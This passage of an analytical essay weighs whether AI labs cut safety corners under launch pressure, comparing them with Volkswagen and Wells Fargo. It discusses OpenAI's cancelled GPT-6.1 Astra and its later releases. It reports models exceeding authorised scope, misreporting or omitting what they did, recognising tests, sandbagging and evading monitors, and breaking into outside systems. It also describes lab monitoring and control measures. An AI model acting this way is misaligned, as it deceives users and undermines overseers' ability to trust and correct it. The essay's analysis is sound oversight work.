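A researcher who resigns two weeks before a launch protects her conscience, but her colleagues can finish the work. Very few people at a lab have the authority to stop the launch. When OpenAI's testers complained that they had only one week to test GPT-4o, the company still launched the model on schedule.

The frameworks give executives most of the authority. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the officer in charge of the safety policy had to approve certain releases, but the company had no permanent body to challenge management. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for having people to advise and challenge management on risk,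 and most frameworks left it unclear who could veto a release.

Staff have more power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. A lab could hardly launch a model if most of its engineers refused to work on it. But the OpenAI employees were trying to restore their chief executive, and nobody has organised a comparable refusal over a safety review. Such a refusal would require many employees to agree that a particular launch was unacceptable, often based on test results that only a few of them had seen.

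Their bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of the work. In June 2026, as Nolan notes, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software. Volkswagen needed engineers like Liang to write the defeat device, and they could have prevented it by all refusing. A lab that can give the same task to a model needs fewer people to agree, though someone would still have to give the instruction and the model might refuse.

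### Who stays behind

Resignations could gradually leave a lab with fewer people who are willing to object. Suppose 20 of the 100 people on a team would object to a misleading safety report. If 30% of those 20 leave each year but only 10% of the others do, and the lab hires no replacements, then after two years about 10 of the remaining 75 would object, or 13%. The chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include at least one objector falls from about two-thirds to about half.

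A lab known for rushing might attract replacements who don't mind rushing, while a lab that hires heavily for safety could replace the critics it lost. There is some evidence of such losses at OpenAI, where about half of Rosie Campbell's team left when the company dissolved it. But if Marks is right that the most senior people are the most worried, Anthropic still has critics despite resignations.

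People who leave can still help by speaking more freely than those who stay, but they gradually lose touch with what happens inside, as Kokotajlo had by the time OpenAI tested o3. Someone who stays can see the results and may be able to correct them before anyone relies on them, but only if she keeps objecting after she is first overruled. Volkswagen engineers lost the argument over the defeat device in 2006, and their department spent the following years making it work better.

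## Whether a sense of mission restrains or excuses cutting corners

Some researchers stay at a lab after losing an argument about safety because they believe in the lab's mission. Mission identity means staff see their work as serving a purpose beyond profit. It could make them refuse to hide a danger to meet a launch deadline, but it could also persuade them that the launch matters more than following a rule.

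### Why people who want safe AI might refuse to cheat

The labs describe their purposes in lofty terms, and Felstead (2025) quotes several of them in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic calls itself "dedicated to building systems that people can rely on", and Google DeepMind says it is working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone".

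Such statements are easy to write, but a lab's reputation for safety may affect who applies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If he is right, Anthropic employs many people who would see faking a safety test as a betrayal of their reason for working there. A tester who filed a false report would also be hiding from her colleagues the kind of danger she had joined to prevent.

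### The argument from less careful rivals

A lab can also use the same mission to justify a shortcut, usually by arguing that falling behind would let a less careful lab lead. Anthropic has described its decision to build AI as "a calculated bet". In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, the company says that if others will build powerful AI anyway, it would prefer careful labs to lead and does not want to "cede that ground" to less careful ones. After the White House accord of September 2026, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

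To justify cutting a safety review short to meet a launch deadline, the argument needs five premises:

1. Rivals will build equally powerful systems whether or not this lab does.
2. The lab in the lead has the most influence over how safe AI turns out to be.
3. This lab is more careful than the rival that would otherwise lead.
4. Meeting this deadline makes a real difference to who leads.
5. The shortcut adds less danger than losing the lead would.

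All five could be true at once, and then the shortcut would be the safer choice. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of leading, and the chance of a disaster is 6% if it leads and 10% if its rival does. The overall risk is then 8%. If an extra week of testing lowered the lab's chance of leading to 49%, it would still reduce the overall risk as long as it cut the lab's own 6% risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, which seems a small improvement to expect from a week of testing.

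Now suppose the staff believe the risk under their rival would be 60%. To be worth the delay, the week of testing would have to cut the lab's own risk by about 1.1 points, nearly a fifth of it. The worse people think of their rivals, the more testing they can justify skipping. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and staff who admire their own lab are poorly placed to guess them.

If staff assumed that a rival's victory meant human extinction and their own meant safety, the argument would excuse almost anything, including any lie that slightly improved their chance of winning. Repeated shortcuts also undermine the argument, because each one makes the lab less careful. If the lab's risk rises to 10%, the public gains nothing from its lead.

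Staff at every lab can make this argument, although at most one lab can be the most careful. If two labs each skip a week of testing for fear of falling behind the other, both become more dangerous and neither gets ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that it and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety.

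OpenAI's Charter, which warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", contains a promise that would keep the company's mission from becoming an excuse to race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Someone who cared only about a safe outcome should be content to lose to a careful rival. A lab that cannot name any rival it would be content to lose to, or any test result that would make it slow down, may be using its mission to justify ordinary ambition.

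Even when all five premises hold, they support an open decision to launch early, not a false report. The lab's leaders need the real test results to judge whether the shortcut adds less danger than losing the lead. Even if a tester has good motives for inventing a reassuring result, she prevents them from making that judgement.

### Research on wrongdoing for an employer's benefit

*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) defines unethical pro-organizational behaviour as unethical acts that employees commit "with the intent to benefit their organization, its members, or both". An article from Purdue University gives the example of an employee who hides a defect to protect the firm's quarterly results.

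In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) tested whether people who identify strongly with their employer act unethically to help it more often. They surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously in two field studies and also measured positive reciprocity beliefs, the belief that people should repay good treatment. They expected workers who identified more strongly to do this more often overall, and the link to be stronger among those who held this belief.

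*Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an article from Bingham's university, BYU, reports that only the second prediction held up. Employees who identified strongly with their company were more likely to do wrong for it when they also believed strongly in repaying good treatment. Believing in the company's mission was not enough by itself. The researchers had imagined a community activist at a manufacturer that prides itself on its social programmes. They had expected her commitment to make her more willing to cut corners, but the results suggested that she would also have to feel that the company had treated her well and that she owed it something.

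AI labs may meet that condition more often than most employers. They pay researchers very well, give them interesting problems and plenty of computing power, and sometimes let them criticise the industry in public. An employee who is grateful and believes in repaying favours might be tempted to help the lab through a difficult launch. Nobody seems to have tested this at an AI lab. The original studies were surveys, so they cannot show that identification caused the wrongdoing.

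The surveys also measured attachment to an employer, which is different from attachment to a cause. A researcher who cares mainly about safe AI may see her lab as a means to that end, and she could leave or report it if it stopped serving that purpose. Someone who believes her lab is humanity's best hope would find it harder to do either, because harming the lab would feel like harming the cause.

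Identifying with an organisation can also make employees less willing to do wrong for a manager. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, argue that when wrongdoing on behalf of a supervisor damages the organisation, employees who identify with the organisation should feel obliged not to take part, though less so where they see favouritism. An AI researcher who is loyal to her lab might refuse to hide a bad result for a manager who only wants to meet his deadline.

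*The Dark Side of Organizational Identification* makes a much stronger claim, that strongly identified employees have the "sole objective" of promoting their organisation, even by unethical means. If that were generally true, Umphress and colleagues should have found that identification alone was enough to lead employees to act unethically for their organisation.

Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show modest relationships. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 studies with 18,074 participants. Wrongdoing for the organisation had a correlation of 0.226 with organisational citizenship, which means voluntarily doing more than the job requires. That would account for about 5% of the variation. The correlation with negative attitudes to work was about as large, at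 0.242 (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.376). People who do wrong for their employer are therefore slightly more helpful than average but slightly less happy at work, which does not fit a simple picture of devoted believers. Neither figure measures the effect of identifying with the organisation.

How people feel after cutting corners for their employer may determine whether they do it again. Zou, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, combined 49 samples totalling 83,810 participants. Pride was linked to excusing further wrongdoing, but also to some good behaviour. Guilt and shame moved people to make amends. A strong sense of mission could affect these feelings more than it affects the first decision to cut corners. A tester who skipped eight checks to save herself trouble would probably feel guilty, but if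 she thought she had stopped a reckless rival from taking the lead, she might feel proud and skip more next time.

### Clean diesel and customers first

Volkswagen and Wells Fargo also gave their staff reasons to feel good about their work, but those reasons did not prevent the cheating. Volkswagen's engineers took pride in their engineering, and the company sold its diesels as clean. Wells Fargo's published values put customers first.

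Wells Fargo's values may have made its sales goals easier to defend, because a manager could describe every extra product as a service to the customer. But the staff who opened fake accounts mostly said they did it because they feared losing their jobs. The bank's values apparently did little to restrain them, and there is no sign that they acted out of devotion to the bank.

Volkswagen is closer to what Umphress and colleagues studied, since the company admitted that its employees had acted at least partly for its benefit. Pride in engineering could have made it harder for the employees to admit that they could not build the car, although the statement of facts has no evidence of how they felt.

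An AI researcher can believe that her lab makes the world safer by staying ahead, so the lab's mission gives her a reason to launch on time as well as a reason to test thoroughly. By contrast, cheating contradicted the stated values of Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, and no reading of those values called for it. A Volkswagen engineer could not plausibly believe that selling a polluting diesel would protect Americans from a worse one.

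The stakes are also much larger, which strengthens both reasons. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong motive to report a dangerous result, but she may also find it absurd to worry about eight missing checks if she thinks the wrong company is about to win.

The argument about less careful rivals has much more influence at labs that consider themselves the careful ones, above all Anthropic, than at other labs. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's goal for Llama 4 was to lead, and he could want that without any theory about safety.

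### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement says that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the share sale raised over $81 billion.

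The Center charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as a core advantage, dropped its own commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The charge about investors is well supported. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the same document to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic may sincerely believe both things, but it has raised money on the expectation that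 it will do something it considers dangerous.

The number of signatories is weaker evidence. They include campaigners who want to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, have founded AI companies. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the statement does not accuse the company's staff of falsifying any test.

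Anthropic's account of why it stays at the frontier comes mainly from Dario Amodei. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. His alternative is a "race to the top", in which a successful lab shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. In November, he denied that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also acknowledged a tension, since a leading lab has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

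He can point to real sacrifices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes his October reply to criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, in which he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. They included biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled several of the decisions.

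Amodei's argument supports staying close to the leading labs, but it gives staff little reason to rush to meet any particular launch deadline. He writes that the race to the top works better from the lead but still works to some extent from behind. A lab that launches two weeks late to finish its tests remains at the frontier and keeps nearly all of its influence. The company's comment about second place suggested much more urgency, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled that comment better.

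He made the same concession about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. After its models had broken into outside systems, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The letter's explanation could have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents itself. But a company that believes its own success is good for the world has an extra reason to accept the more favorable explanation of its failures, and here it gave that explanation to lawmakers who could regulate it.

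Nate Soares, one of the signatories, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason must do everything in their power to change the circumstances (posting as So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

Eleven days later, Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. This is at least a step towards what Soares wants. But Calvin has complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

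Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Now that the company has dropped its written commitment to pause, that promise depends heavily on what its leaders believe. A written rule about which results require a delay would better protect a tester who gets a bad result two days before a launch. Her managers could then postpone the launch without having to conclude that AI can't be built safely.

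## Releases that labs delayed or cancelled on safety grounds

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model launch planned for the following month after bad safety results. Labs have also paused training runs and withheld strong models from most customers. These decisions are the best evidence against the comparison with Volkswagen, whose supervisors knew in 2006 that their engine could not pass the emissions test without cheating and went ahead anyway.

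### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest public model, on 3 September. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, which would have been a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the model. The company confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

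*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two of the company's own evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray writes that Jain described high levels of deception and a model that went beyond its instructions without checking back.

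The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks a model to tidy a shared folder and it deletes a colleague's files. The user can restore them if the model reports the deletion, but if it reports that it only renamed a few documents, nobody may notice until the colleague needs the files.

In the GPT-6.1 case, OpenAI's testers got an unwelcome result, and people with the power to stop the launch heard about it and did so. Volkswagen's engineers also took their objections to the head of their department, but he did not change the plan. The GPT-6.1 case is therefore good evidence that staff at a leading lab can report a failure and have leaders act on it. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew whether the testers had to fight for the decision.

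OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers who pay for a model to work on its own do not want it to exceed its instructions and lie about doing so. The excess NOx from Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, did buyers no harm they could notice and mostly hurt other people. A lab might be less willing to cancel a model that its users liked but that endangered other people.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had called for slower development that same month, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Launching a model with known deception problems a few weeks later would also have been embarrassing and harder to defend.

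### What outside experts thought

British academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

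Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision "great news" but objected to leaving such choices to a company's voluntary process. He said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed would not necessarily fix the underlying fault, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement extended beyond those tests.

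Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by slowing down. He said that the more AI companies talked about it, the less change he saw, and he wanted governments to set enforceable limits. None of the three disputed that OpenAI was right to hold the model back.

### A successor seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers got their next Astra model 17 to 47 days later than planned. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

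The improvement in safety is harder to see. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception".

The new model's fault closely resembles one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, since both models reported their actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra did. The new fault may have been much milder, and leaving out an obstacle is not as bad as inventing a result. OpenAI may also have accepted a somewhat worse score the second time because it did not want to cancel again. The highlights compare the new model only with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much of the cancelled model's problem OpenAI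 fixed.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less trustworthy as models improve. He may be too pessimistic about the scores, but a pass is less informative when a model recognises tests more often.

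OpenAI was still changing the model shortly before the launch. Early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped tasks too soon, and OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If outside reviewers tried an outdated version, some safety tests may have used one too.

OpenAI disclosed the new model's weaknesses, so the release does not resemble Volkswagen's concealment. But the case that GPT-6.1 Astra failed a firm standard is weaker because OpenAI soon released this new model with a related fault.

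### The "Critical" rating and the August pauses

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and raise its alignment standards.

OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. These runs, for future versions of Astra, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

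On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It delayed the model's release and said it would stop internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI may have been the first lab to publicly slow a model because of such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

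A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

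With a model at this level, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra acting without permission, even during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *Path to Astra* describe the main measures:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests and to refuse more of them from accounts it considered risky.
- Separate software checked conversations for misuse, and other software watched the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task.
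- Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced hacking abilities.
- Inside the company, engineers encrypted saved versions, isolated the systems that ran them and monitored everything the models did. A model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping hackers, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past the model, so other safeguards had to catch them.

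OpenAI also built a test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved much more on the test that resembled a known failure, which is the pattern Barez warned about, but halving the flags on ordinary tasks is still progress.

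OpenAI disclosed that one problem had gotten worse. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and could sometimes get past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model.

The delay of GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a lab's own rule can hold up a launch. But a lab can more easily announce that its model is too good at hacking than that it lies to users, because the first admission also advertises the model. At the launch, Altman said OpenAI had taken extra time to meet its safety standards and that customers would find the model "worth the wait" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*). To cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to admit something much less flattering.

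### Anthropic's restricted release and delayed training

Several months earlier, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview through more than 40 partner organisations instead of selling it to everyone, according to the news site NCT. The programme, called Glasswing, was meant to give people who defend computer systems access to the model's hacking capabilities.

Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic sales, but it does not prove that the company would give up a model altogether, because Anthropic kept Mythos, could still use it internally and got a good deal of attention for it. Other labs have since adopted similar arrangements. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI and Google also reserve their most capable hacking tools for approved users. Each lab loses less by restricting its tools when all the leading labs do so.

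Limiting which customers can use a model also does nothing about what the model might do inside the lab. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

A delay to pre-training may be a greater sacrifice than a restricted release, because it postpones everything that follows. It also protects against a danger that customers never see. But the spokesperson did not identify the model or say whether the delay lasted days or months, so the remark is only weak evidence about how Anthropic behaves under a deadline.

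### What OpenAI requires before training and release

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed a safety requirement for much earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that producing such a case is an aspiration, since each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

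OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and release. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has gone online. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

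Requirements at these earlier stages should reduce the pressure just before a launch. A team that has to show its model is safe before training continues will find some problems months before marketing staff have chosen a date, when a delay disappoints far fewer people than it would two weeks before release.

The requirements could also create a new deadline. A training run occupies expensive chips, so a team that has not finished its documentation may feel the same pressure to rush that testers once felt before a launch. OpenAI decides whether the documentation is good enough, and it can weaken the rules later, as labs have done with their safety frameworks.

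### What the delays cost

OpenAI says it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Greg Brockman made the claim in a post, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. OpenAI has some reason to emphasise the disadvantage, because the post asks for common rules that would slow its rivals too. But a lab that stops alone could plausibly fall behind.

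OpenAI could probably afford to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. In the earlier example, a lab has revenue of $20 billion a year and a new model would raise it by 5%, so a delay of 17 to 47 days would cost the lab about $47 million to $129 million. OpenAI's actual loss could have been very different, since releasing a weak or dishonest model might also have driven customers away.

OpenAI could meanwhile keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old at the time of the cancellation. It also released other models, updating the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October and publishing safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It could presumably reuse much of its work on the cancelled model in GPT-6.2.

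Safeguards also cost money after a release. OpenAI wrote that monitoring Astra whenever it used tools took significant computing power. It also warned that the stricter safeguards in GPT-6.2 might obstruct legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). These burdens last as long as the model is on sale, and customers notice them, which suggests that OpenAI wanted more than the appearance of caution.

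### Compromises that nobody announces

Labs get credit for cancelling a model but have no reason to announce that they lowered a standard to avoid cancelling one, so the public record will make them look more cautious than they are. For example, a lab that stopped only one in ten launches with bad results would typically have one cancellation to cite after ten such results.

OpenAI released seven models between 3 September and 17 November 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It is known to have cancelled one. All seven may have deserved release, but nobody outside the company knows how many had results that worried the testers, or how often leaders overruled them.

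Labs disclose some compromises. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor and that GPT-6.2 Astra left out more obstacles. Outsiders could judge such decisions better if each lab published how many models it reviewed for safety, how many failed at first, and what it changed before releasing them. The auditors who were promised under the White House accord could check those numbers.

Some cancellations may also stay secret. OpenAI confirmed this one only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and a lab that quietly abandons a bad model gets no public credit. But unreported cancellations give the public no assurance about the models that labs did release.

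In each of these cases, the company also made the decision itself. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests and judged that its safeguards were good enough. The same leaders could have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra, and they might do so next time if a rival is further ahead.

### What Volkswagen would have had to do in 2006

To match OpenAI's decision, Volkswagen's head of engine development would have had to side with the engineers who objected to the defeat device and cancel the American launch. Volkswagen would then have had to confirm publicly that the engine exceeded the emissions limit and sell it only once it met that limit without the device.

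OpenAI's customers waited about seven weeks for a better model. Volkswagen could have needed years to redesign its car, and in the meantime it would have had no new diesel to sell in America.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it did not need a regulator's certificate to release it. In that respect it did more than Volkswagen would have done by cancelling its launch, which would only have meant obeying the law.

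OpenAI would have faced Volkswagen's choice only if GPT-6.2 Astra and the version after it had failed in the same way while Anthropic and Google kept releasing better models. No lab is known to have accepted bad news under those conditions. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic fear that their strongest unreleased models cannot be made safe enough to sell, so the labs may soon face that choice.
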